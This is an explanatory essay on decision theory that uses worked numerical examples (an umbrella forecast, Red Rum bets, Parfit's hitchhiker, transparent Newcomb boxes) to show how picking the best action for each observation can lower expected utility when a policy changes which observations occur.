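# Why choosing the best action for each observation can lower expected utility when the policy changes which observations occur

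## Observations, policies and expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. In one of its puzzles, a traveller is stranded in a desert. The driver who stops is very good at telling whether people mean what they say, and will take the traveller to town only if they expect the traveller to pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. A traveller who knows this and never acts at a loss cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves.

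In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) introduced the case of a motorist whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight and who offers the only other driver there a great reward for a lift home. Parfit's motorist is "transparent", meaning that a blush or a tone of voice gives away every lie. In later versions, the driver is instead skilled at detecting lies. The driver in Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* has spent a lifetime studying facial expressions and wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The LessWrong Wiki's *Parfit's hitchhiker* presents the same difficulty with a price of $100.

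The traveller's case seems to show that an agent can do worse overall by picking the best action in every situation it might face. Keeping the money is the better action in town, but the people who reach town are the ones who would hand it over. This is puzzling because an agent that always picks the best action would seem to do at least as well overall as one that sometimes picks a worse one. Resolving the puzzle requires separating the value of an action after the agent has learned something from the value of a whole plan before it has learned anything. A simple example with an umbrella is enough to define both values.

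### An umbrella and a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is worth 0 to her, staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry without it is worth 10. These numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly she prefers each outcome and need not stand for money or pleasure. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she does better to take it.

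The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 2, 4 and 8, she would rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would now have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4.

So far the walker learns nothing before she decides. Suppose now that she first hears a forecast, from a rather cautious forecaster who announces rain more often than it falls. A hundred typical mornings look like this:

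| | Rain falls | No rain falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Rain still falls on 60 mornings in 100, so the *prior probability* of rain, before the walker observes anything, is 0.6. After she hears the forecast, she needs a *conditional probability*. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both A and B hold, divided by the probability of B. The probability of rain is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 given a forecast of rain, and 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 given a forecast of dry weather.

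An *observation*, written o, is what the agent learns before it acts. Exactly one of the possible observations occurs. In this example, they are the two forecasts, "rain" and "dry". An *action* is what the agent then does. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, including those that do not occur. A walker who hears "rain" and picks up her umbrella has performed one action, but her policy also covers what she would have done if she had heard "dry".

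With two actions and two observations, there are four policies. The textbook chapter *Dealing with observations* gives the general formula, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. The number of policies therefore grows quickly, and a gambler who sees one of four cards and can fold or challenge has sixteen. A policy can also assign probabilities to actions instead of specifying one, for instance "after a forecast of dry weather, toss a coin".

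The *unconditional expected utility* of a policy π, written V(π), is its expected utility before any observation. In the umbrella example, this is the average utility over the hundred mornings. One policy is to follow the forecast, carrying the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leaving it at home after a forecast of dry weather. On the 80 mornings with a forecast of rain, the walker gets 5 each time. On the other 20, she gets wet 4 times, for 0 each, and stays dry with free hands 16 times, for 10 each. The total is 400 + 0 + 160 = 560, or 5.6 a morning.

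Each policy also has a *conditional expected utility* for each observation, written V(π | o), which is its expected utility given that the agent has made that observation. After a forecast of rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. After a forecast of dry weather it is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Taking it is worth 5 in both cases. All four policies then look like this:

| Policy | Value after a forecast of rain | Value after a forecast of dry weather | V(π) |
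|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Never take it | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Follow the forecast | 5 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |

One way to choose a policy is to take the one with the largest figure in the table's last column. This is the *best policy in advance*, which economists also call ex ante optimal. Another way is *observation-by-observation choice*, which means waiting for the forecast and then taking whichever action has the higher expected utility given that forecast. The walker would take the umbrella after "rain" (5 against 3) and leave it after "dry" (8 against 5). For the walker, both methods lead to the same policy of following the forecast.

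### The law of total expectation

The last column of the table follows from the two columns before it, by a rule that connects the two kinds of expected utility:

V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × V(π | o)

The value of a policy before any observation is the average of its values after each observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. Here P(o | π) is the *observation probability*, the probability of observation o if the agent has policy π. The policy of following the forecast has value 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, the same figure we got by counting mornings. The policy of never taking the umbrella has value 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4, the same as leaving the umbrella when there was no forecast, because someone who ignores the forecast gains nothing from hearing it.

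The rule is an instance of the law of total expectation, which Blitzstein's *Introduction to Probability* explains as dividing up the possibilities, averaging within each slice and then combining the averages. Let u(x) be the utility of an outcome x. Then V(π | o) is the sum of P(x | o, π) × u(x) over all outcomes. Multiplying it by P(o | π) weights each u(x) by P(o | π) × P(x | o, π), which by the definition of conditional probability is the probability under π that both o and x occur. Because exactly one observation occurs, adding these probabilities over all observations gives P(x | π). The total is therefore the sum of P(x | π) × u(x) over all outcomes, which is V(π).

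Blitzstein's theorem requires every slice to have a probability above zero. If an observation can never occur under a policy, the ratio that defines conditional probability has a zero denominator, so V(π | o) is undefined under that definition. The observation then drops out of the sum for V(π). The policy still specifies what the agent *would* do if it made that observation, but that choice does not affect V(π) through the missing term.

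The law holds for each policy separately and does not require observation probabilities to be the same across policies. In the umbrella example they are the same. The forecaster announces rain on 80 mornings in 100 whether the walker always takes her umbrella, never takes it or does the opposite of what the forecast suggests. This assumes that neither the weather nor the forecaster responds to the walker's policy. The assumption is very safe, since forecasters work from pressure readings, but the law would hold even if the forecaster checked the walker's policy before making the forecast.

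Textbook models of decision usually assume that the agent's policy doesn't affect which observations occur. In *Dealing with observations*, nature first draws the state of the world and the observation together from a fixed probability distribution. The agent then sees the observation and acts. Because the observation is drawn before the agent acts, and no one forecasts the agent's policy, the policy can't make any observation more or less likely.

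In this example, the value of a policy after a forecast of rain depends only on what the walker does after that forecast, not on her plan for the other one. The second column of the table therefore contains only two different numbers, one for each action. Like the previous feature, this one results from how the example is set up and may not hold in other cases.

### Newcomb's problem

Nothing the walker does changes the chance of rain. Many choices do change the chances of what follows, and expected utility must then use probabilities that depend on the act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who would rather not study for an exam. She puts her chance of passing at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not; failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does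 not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If she used the same probability of passing for both acts, not studying would have the higher expected utility whatever that probability was.

So she needs the probability of passing if she studies. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand that "if". The disagreement doesn't matter for the student, because studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it, but it does matter in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

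In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a *predictor* forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. The predictor has an excellent record, and the agent knows all of this. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes a restatement by Nozick that adds a rule to stop the agent from evading prediction by tossing a coin. Under this rule, the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random.

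| | Predictor expected the opaque box alone | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent judges an act by the outcome she should expect given the news that she performs it, using the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | act). Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes, and that utility is proportional to money. If she takes only the opaque box, the probability that it contains the million is 0.95, so the act is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. If she takes both boxes, that probability is 0.05, so the act is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and with these payoffs it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Gallow's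 *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* sums up EDT as the view that you should give yourself good news about the world.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent judges an act by the outcome she expects it to cause. By the time she chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and her choice cannot change that. She therefore uses the same probability, x, for the million under both acts. Taking the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000x, and taking both is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, which is larger by 1,000 for every value of x, so CDT favours taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several ways of making the idea exact. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses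 about what the agent cannot influence. These versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

EDT and CDT also agree about the umbrella. Once the walker has heard the forecast, picking up the umbrella neither causes rain nor is further evidence of it, so both calculations use the same probabilities and give the same result.

In the standard form of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing before she chooses, because the opaque box stays shut. There is only one possible observation, so a policy is the same thing as an act, and the law of total expectation has a single term. The stranded traveller learns before deciding whether to pay that the driver has agreed and the desert is behind them. Followers of EDT and CDT ordinarily apply their rule using the beliefs they have after the observation. An agent can also apply a rule to whole policies, using the beliefs she had before it. Wei Dai's updateless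 decision theory does this. In the Alignment Forum's definition, the best agent is the one whose mapping from observations to actions has the highest expected utility by its prior beliefs.

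## Why free information normally cannot hurt

The walker raised her expected utility from 5 to 5.6 by following the forecast. A worse forecaster might not have helped her, but it is hard to see how listening could have left her with less than 5, since she could have carried the umbrella whatever she heard.

*Good's theorem*, named after the statistician I. J. Good, generalizes this thought. If an agent can make a free observation before choosing, her expected utility is at least as high if she makes it as if she doesn't. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count an observation as free only if it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunity, so the theorem doesn't imply that people should read everything on a subject before writing about it. The expected utility is calculated from the probabilities the agent has before she observes, so a free tip can still mislead her.

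### From Ramsey's manuscript to Good's note

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed a puzzle about evidence, which Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor can work out the probability that a horse called Eclipse wins from the jockey alone, or from the jockey together with everything else she knows about the race. Ayer was challenging the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, both probabilities are correct relative to their own evidence, and it is unclear why she should bet by the better-informed one. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, in which he answered that using the extra evidence never lowers the expected utility of her choice, as long as collecting and using it takes almost no money or effort.

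John Maynard Keynes had raised much the same question in 1921, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had answered it in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of an unknown proposition, and argued that the curve bends upwards throughout. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* why this shape means that free information cannot hurt. An agent who will learn whether the proposition is true before she acts will end up at one end of the curve or the other. Her expected utility now therefore lies on the straight line joining the two ends, which never dips below the curve.

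Ramsey's pages were not published until 1990. Before then, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument about a series of bets in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's informal reason for the theorem was that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

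### The proof

Let s be a possible state of the world, P(s) its probability, and u(a, s) the utility of action a in that state. Let o be a fact the agent might learn by looking, such as that a tipster made a particular forecast, and let P(o) be its probability. Whether o holds does not depend on whether she looks.

**Line 1.** An agent who chooses without looking takes the action with the highest expected utility:

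V(choose now) = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

**Line 2.** By the law of total probability, P(s) = Σₒ P(o) × P(s | o). Write V(a | o) for the expected utility of action a given o, which is Σₛ P(s | o) × u(a, s). Substituting into line 1 gives:

V(choose now) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o) × V(a | o)

**Line 3.** An agent who looks first takes the best action after each observation:

V(look first) = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ V(a | o)

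**Line 4.** Let a\* be the action she would take without looking. It is one of the actions available after every observation, so for each o:

maxₐ V(a | o) ≥ V(a\* | o)

**Line 5.** Multiply both sides by P(o) and add up over all observations:

Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ V(a | o) ≥ Σₒ P(o) × V(a\* | o)

The left-hand side, an average of maxima, is V(look first), and the right-hand side, the maximum of an average, is V(choose now), which completes the proof. Looking first is strictly better unless one action is best after every observation with positive probability, in which case the two values are equal.

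Ahmed and Salow compare this with taxation. A government wants to maximize total after-tax income in the United States. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or it can give each part of the country, such as Alabama or Wyoming, the regime that works best there. The tailored regimes do at least as well as any uniform regime in each part of the country, so they do at least as well in total. The parts of the country stand for observations, and their populations stand for the probabilities of those observations.

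### A bet on Red Rum

Ahmed and Salow apply the theorem to a horse called Red Rum. A bettor can stake $1 on him, gaining $1 if he wins and losing $1 if he does not, or she can keep out. Before deciding, she can listen to a tipster, who will forecast either a win or a loss. Ahmed and Salow leave the probabilities as letters. Suppose that a hundred races of this kind would go as follows:

| | Red Rum wins | Red Rum loses | Total |
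|---|---|---|---|
| Tip to win | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Tip to lose | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A bettor who ignores the tip should bet, since each bet is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = $0.10 on average. If she listens, a bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = $0.60 after a tip to win and 0.3 − 0.7 = −$0.40 after a tip to lose. She therefore bets only after a tip to win, and averages 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = $0.30. The extra $0.20 comes entirely from skipping the bets after a tip to lose. Over 100 opportunities to bet, she misses an average of 15 winners this way but avoids 35 losers.

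The tipster need not be reliable. If he were usually wrong, so that the two rows of the table changed places, she would bet after tips to lose and still average $0.30. A tip can also be informative but worth nothing to her. If Red Rum won 35 of the 50 races after a tip to win and 30 of the 50 after a tip to lose, the tip would change her estimate of his chances, but she would bet either way and average $0.30 whether or not she listened.

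### What the proof takes for granted

Good's algebra is correct, so free information can do harm only when one of his assumptions fails. In several well-known cases, an assumption fails for reasons unrelated to the stranded traveller.

One assumption is that looking changes neither the thing observed nor what the actions are worth. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and lights it beforehand to check that it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes the suspense. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and leave her preferring the biography, so she does better to choose without it. In both cases, V(a | o) stands for different quantities in lines 2 and 3. For example, striking a dry match is worth more if it has not already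 been burned to test it.

The possible lessons must also form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true whatever happens. Ahmed and Salow's counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in sixty directions. An observer can read it only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and she will lose because 53 is odd. When the number is even, she will bet on odd and lose too, so she does better not to look.

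The lessons here overlap, because "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true when the hand is at 52. If people could always tell what their evidence is, the observer could work out the exact position from the fact that she had learned "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow reply that it is far from obvious that people can always tell this, and that a supposed platitude about looking before leaping should not depend on it. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that such failures are hard to avoid if evidence can include facts about the outside world. For example, an observer looking at a white wall under red light has no clue that she isn't seeing a red one.

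Finally, the agent must be certain that she will respond rationally to what she learns. After observing o, she must *conditionalize*, adopting her old probabilities given o as her new ones, and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of the result, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst action available.

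Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that doubt about one's own updating can be enough to make refusing free information rational, even for someone who in fact always updates correctly. The Red Rum bettor might fear that she will get the tip backwards, betting after a tip that the horse will lose and not betting after a tip that it will win. That would average 0.5 × (−0.40) = −$0.20. If she thinks the probability of this mistake is above 0.4, she expects less from listening than the $0.10 she expects from betting at once.

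### The same probabilities on both sides

The assumption that matters for the traveller enters the proof at line 5. Line 4 compares two actions after the same observation and holds however likely that observation is. Line 5 turns this into a comparison of totals by multiplying both sides by P(o), which preserves the inequality only because both sides are multiplied by the same number.

That number has two different jobs. In line 2 it is the probability that o is true if the agent does a\* without looking. In line 3 it is the probability that o is true if she looks and then takes the best action. Writing P(o) in both places assumes that these are equal. If they can differ, the two totals are

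Σₒ P(o | π) × maxₐ V(a | o)  and  Σₒ P(o | a\*) × V(a\* | o)

where π is the policy of taking the best action after each observation. Each conditional value in the first total is at least as large as its counterpart in the second. The first total can still be smaller, if π makes the observations with low values more likely.

One change to the Red Rum bet makes following the tip worse than ignoring it. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win whenever the horse looks fit, and the trainer learns each bettor's policy before preparing the horse. The trainer has the horse fit half the time, as before, if the bettor will bet regardless of the tip, but one time in ten if the bettor will bet only after a tip to win. A bet is still worth $0.60 after a tip to win and −$0.40 after a tip to lose, and betting regardless is still worth $0.10. But following the tip is now worth 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0 = $0.06.

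The bettor loses because her policy changes how often she hears each tip, not for the reasons in the earlier counterexamples. Hearing the tip does no harm by itself, because a bettor who hears it and bets anyway gets the same $0.10 as one who never hears it. The two tips form a partition, and the bettor updates and chooses without error. A similar loss could occur in the tax comparison if people responded to the patchwork by moving to poorer parts of the country. The patchwork could then raise income per head in every part and still lower the national total.

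In Savage's framework, an agent's policy cannot change how likely each observation is, because each state has one probability whatever the agent does. Neth states explicitly that actions must be causally and probabilistically independent of states. Evidential decision theory (EDT) does not require this independence, and Skyrms points out that Good's theorem then fails, since a follower of EDT may refuse a free look inside Newcomb's opaque box. Wheeler finds the same kind of dependence in games where a player does worse because an opponent knows that she is informed.

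Schwarz rebuilds the proof without taking fixed probabilities for granted, and finds that it needs two conditions. They must hold for every action a and every observation o:

- **Condition (i):** o is as probable on the supposition that the agent chooses now and does a as on the supposition that she looks first.
- **Condition (ii):** if o is true, she is as likely to get any given amount of utility by doing a without finding out o as by doing a after finding it out.

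Under EDT, supposing something means conditionalizing on it. If N is choosing now, L is looking first and x is an outcome, the conditions become P(o | N, a) = P(o | L) and P(x | N, a, o) = P(x | L, a, o). Under CDT, the supposition is about what would happen if she chose one way or the other, and the formulas do not simplify as neatly.

The crime novel example breaks condition (ii), because the same book gives less pleasure to a reader who already knows who the villain is. The trainer example breaks condition (i) but not (ii), because the horse is fit with probability 0.5 if the bettor bets without listening, and with probability 0.1 if she listens and then does what is best.

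Schwarz calls the formula in line 3 a "hand-wavy shortcut" because it weights each observation by the probability the agent gives it now. The agent needs the probability the observation would have if she looked. The two probabilities may differ greatly when she is nearly sure that she won't look.

Skyrms and Schwarz disagree about how widely the theorem holds in CDT. Skyrms argues that it holds quite generally, provided the information is free and concerns only the state of the world, which the agent's choice cannot alter in his version of CDT. Schwarz doubts this and offers a case in which a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes the agent would take without further evidence, and has put $1 in that box. An agent who chooses without further evidence can expect to get the dollar. If she first reads a note about which box contains it, and is 90 per cent confident that the note is correct,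 she will follow the note and can expect only $0.90.

In Schwarz's case, the argument first fails at line 1, because the value of choosing now is not the value of the best action. If the agent has no idea which box she will take, under CDT each is worth about $0.50, because either might hold the dollar. But she is confident that the psychologist has foreseen her choice, so choosing between the boxes is worth $1 to her.

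### Making an action depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow instead question the theorem's partition assumption and its reliance on the Independence axiom of decision theory. Under this axiom, if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect which gamble the agent prefers. The axiom does not concern whether observations are independent of the agent's policy.

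Many people violate the axiom in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C, perhaps because D is a certain million. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have both preferences, because C and D are A and B with an extra million added when the number is 12 or higher. Suppose that someone with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. If it is not, A is the same gamble as C, and B is the same as D, so she must rank A against B as she ranks C against D. In one of the two choices, she will therefore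 be willing to take the gamble she rejected beforehand, and in that choice she would rather not find out.

A standard defence of the axiom is that such a person would pay a bookie $1 to keep the information from her. Ahmed and Salow claim only that her preferences are not obviously irrational. They conclude that Good's theorem is not a platitude and replace it with a weaker principle, *Conditionality*. Under it, a rational agent makes her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely.

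Someone who can make an action depend on the answer to a question can still choose the same action for every answer. For example, someone betting on a coin who can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow could bet on heads either way, or on heads if it rains and tails if it does not. Each of these is a policy, with the answer to the question in place of the observation. Conditionality follows because the policies include every original action, taken regardless of the answer, so the best policy is at least as good as the best original action.

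This argument does not require the agent to maximise expected utility, only to have preferences consistent enough for numbers to represent their order. She does not have to learn anything either, since she could program a computer to place the bet according to the coin's metal and never find out what the metal was.

Ahmed and Salow need two more premises to recover Good's theorem from Conditionality. The first, Questions, is that any observation gives the complete answer to some question. The second, Equivalence, is that a rational agent who chooses after learning the answer gets the same result as if she had chosen a policy beforehand. The clock is a counterexample to Questions, because its overlapping lessons cannot all be complete answers to one question. The Allais preferences are a counterexample to Equivalence, because the observation makes the agent willing to do what her preferred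 policy rules out.

In Ahmed and Salow's framework, each possible world has one probability whatever the agent chooses. Without that restriction, Equivalence can fail even for an agent who maximises expected utility and learns the complete answer to a question, as it does for the bettor whose trainer knows her policy. If she chose a policy beforehand, she would bet regardless of the tip, which is worth $0.10, but if she chooses after hearing the tip, she bets only if the tip is to win, which is worth an average of $0.06. Conditionality still holds, since the policy of betting regardless was on her menu. Savage's remark also holds, because she is free to ignore the tip, but she won't ignore it if she always takes the better action after hearing it.

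## Better after every observation, worse overall

If the trainer knows the Red Rum bettor's policy, she averages $0.04 less by following the tip than by betting regardless. Yet once she has heard the tip, following it saves her an expected $0.40 if the tip is that the horse will lose, and makes no difference if the tip is that it will win.

### Splitting a change of policy in two

Let π be the agent's old policy and π′ a new one. By the law of total expectation, the change in value is:

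V(π′) − V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π′) × V(π′ | o) − Σₒ P(o | π) × V(π | o)

The two sums differ both in their probabilities and in their conditional values. To change these one at a time, add and subtract a mixed sum, Σₒ P(o | π) × V(π′ | o), which combines the old probabilities with the new values. Regrouping gives:

V(π′) − V(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × [V(π′ | o) − V(π | o)] + Σₒ [P(o | π′) − P(o | π)] × V(π′ | o)

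The first sum is the *conditional gain*. It measures how much better the agent does given each observation, keeping each observation as likely as it was under the old policy. The second sum is the *reweighting effect*, which is what she gains or loses because the new policy changes how likely each observation is.

If π′ does at least as well as π after every observation, no term in the conditional gain is negative, but the reweighting effect can still be negative. The observation probabilities sum to 1 under either policy, so if π′ makes one observation more likely, it must make at least one other less likely. If π′ shifts probability from observations with high values to observations with low ones, the reweighting effect is negative and can easily outweigh the conditional gain.

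For the bettor, the conditional gain is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 = $0.20, which is what the tip was worth to her before the trainer interfered. But the probability of a tip to win, which is worth $0.60 to her, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The extra tips to lose are worth nothing to her because she doesn't bet after them. The reweighting effect is therefore −0.4 × 0.60 = −$0.24, and the total change is −$0.04.

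A second version of the split uses the new probabilities in the conditional gain and the old values in the reweighting effect. For the bettor, the conditional gain would then be +$0.36 and the reweighting effect −$0.40. The total is the same, and the conditional gain still cannot be negative if the new policy does at least as well after every observation. The calculations below use the first version.

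### The traveller in the desert

Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to the stranded traveller, paying the driver costs 10, and death is worth 0. The driver predicts whether the traveller would pay in town, and gives a lift only if she expects payment. Her predictions are right for 90 per cent of people who would pay and 90 per cent of people who would not.

The two possible observations are being in town and being left in the desert. A traveller left in the desert has nothing more to decide, so the policies differ only in what the traveller does in town.

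| Policy | Probability of reaching town | Value in town | Value in the desert | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 | 990 | 0 | 891 |
| Do not pay | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

A traveller who switches from paying to not paying has a conditional gain of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The reweighting effect is (0.1 − 0.9) × 1,000 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 0 = −800, so the switch lowers her expected utility by 791.

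Suppose 1,000 travellers would pay on reaching town and another 1,000 would refuse. Of the payers, 900 reach town and hand over 10 each, while only 100 of the refusers reach town, and they keep their money. Anyone who compared the two groups in town would correctly find that the refusers were better off by 10 each. But that comparison leaves out the travellers still in the desert, who include 900 refusers and only 100 payers.

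Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a driver who is 99 per cent accurate, a price of $1,000 and a death equivalent to losing $1,000,000. If death counts as 0, paying is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. They point out that followers of both EDT and CDT refuse. The CDT follower refuses because paying would gain her nothing once she is in town. The EDT follower takes it as given that she is in town, so paying would only be evidence that she will be $1,000 poorer.

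Resolving to pay while still in the desert does not help the traveller if he would abandon the resolution in town, because the driver is predicting what he would do there. Parfit considers the objection that his motorist could decide to pay, which would certainly be better for him. He replies that the motorist cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. A motorist who knows that he never acts at a loss to himself knows that he will keep the money, whatever he tells himself at the roadside.

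The driver does not need to be very accurate. If her accuracy is r, paying is worth 990r and not paying is worth 1,000(1 − r), so the payer does better whenever r exceeds 1,000/1,990, or about 50.25 per cent. Arbital also notes that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough to create the problem. In general, if the lift is worth S and the price is c, the threshold is S/(2S − c), which rises as the price approaches the value of the lift. Parfit's motorist risks only a night in the desert, so the lift might be worth 30 to him and the reward might cost him 10. His driver would then have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time, and she would be, since he cannot lie convincingly at all.

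These thresholds assume that the driver is equally accurate about both kinds of traveller. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) makes the corresponding assumption explicit for Newcomb's problem, and contrasts it with Isaac Levi's reading, on which the predictor need only be right in most cases overall. If 99 travellers in 100 would pay, a driver who picks up everybody is right 99 per cent of the time, but a refuser is as likely to get a lift as anyone else and does better by 10. Whether paying is better depends on the gap between the two probabilities of rescue, and a narrow gap can be enough. If the driver rescued 90 per cent of payers and 89 per cent of refusers, paying would still have the higher expected utility, 891 against 890.

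Modestly accurate predictors are also fairly realistic. Neal describes versions of Newcomb's problem that someone could stage with present-day technology, in which the predictor uses statistical patterns in people's choices. He thinks these predictions could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to imply different choices, though he argues that the rational choice is to take both boxes.

### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

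The refusing traveller gains after only one of her two observations, because she has no choice to make in the desert. In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, the agent gains after both. The payoffs are the usual ones, but both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor puts the million there if she expects that the agent, on seeing it, will take only that box and leave the $1,000.

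Suppose that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, and compare an agent who always takes one box with an agent who always takes both:

| Policy | Probability that the million is there | Value if it is there | Value if it is not | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so the conditional gain is $1,000. The reweighting effect is (0.01 − 0.99) × 1,001,000 + (0.99 − 0.01) × 1,000 = −$980,000. She therefore loses $979,000 in expectation by switching to the policy that is better after every observation.

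EDT and CDT recommend different choices when the box is opaque but the same choice when it is transparent. Once the agent has seen the million, its probability is 1 whether she takes one box or both, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. EDT then compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, just as CDT does. If she has seen that the box is empty, both theories compare $1,000 with nothing.

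*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains this with a diagram of what depends on what. In the original problem, the agent's act is evidence of her decision rule, her decision rule is evidence of the prediction, and the prediction affects her payoff. When she can see the prediction's result, she has already conditioned on it, which blocks this path from act to payoff. Only the act's direct effect on the payoff remains, and it favours taking both boxes.

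MacDermott and colleagues compare $11,000 with $990,010 instead of $990,000. The higher figure belongs to an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind only when the million is there. There are four policies in all:

| If the million is there | If it is not | V(π) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both | $990,010 |
| Both | One box | $10,010 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 |

The second policy is the best in advance. The predictor forecasts only what the agent would do if she saw the million, so planning to take the $1,000 when the box is empty doesn't make an empty box more likely. The policy differs from choosing the best action for each observation only when she sees the million, because only her choice in that case affects how likely the box is to be full.

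Yudkowsky and Soares call one-boxing in this problem "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. If the agent takes the $1,000 when the million is missing, her payoffs are each $1,000 more than the traveller's in their version of the desert case. After subtracting that $1,000, she gets $999,000 if she leaves the $1,000 beside the million, $1,000,000 if she takes both, and nothing if the million is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would still pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the picture of dying in the desert, or the thought of betraying someone who has saved one's life, may sway people.

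The exact wording of the predictor's rule matters. Suppose the predictor forecast only whether the agent would take one box, without specifying what the agent would have seen. An agent could then have a policy of taking one box only if the million was missing. If the predictor forecast one box, she would put the million in place and the agent would take both boxes; if she forecast both, she would leave the box empty and the agent would take one. Nobody could predict this agent's choice with 99 per cent accuracy. One remedy is to ban such policies, but MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, for example on what the agent would do if she saw the million. Every policy then gives each observation a definite probability, and no policy can defeat the predictor by contradicting her.

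### An offer to look in the opaque box

A follower of EDT who takes one box when the second is opaque and both when it is transparent should care a good deal about whether she sees inside. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter offers her a free look into the opaque box before she chooses, and tells her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer.

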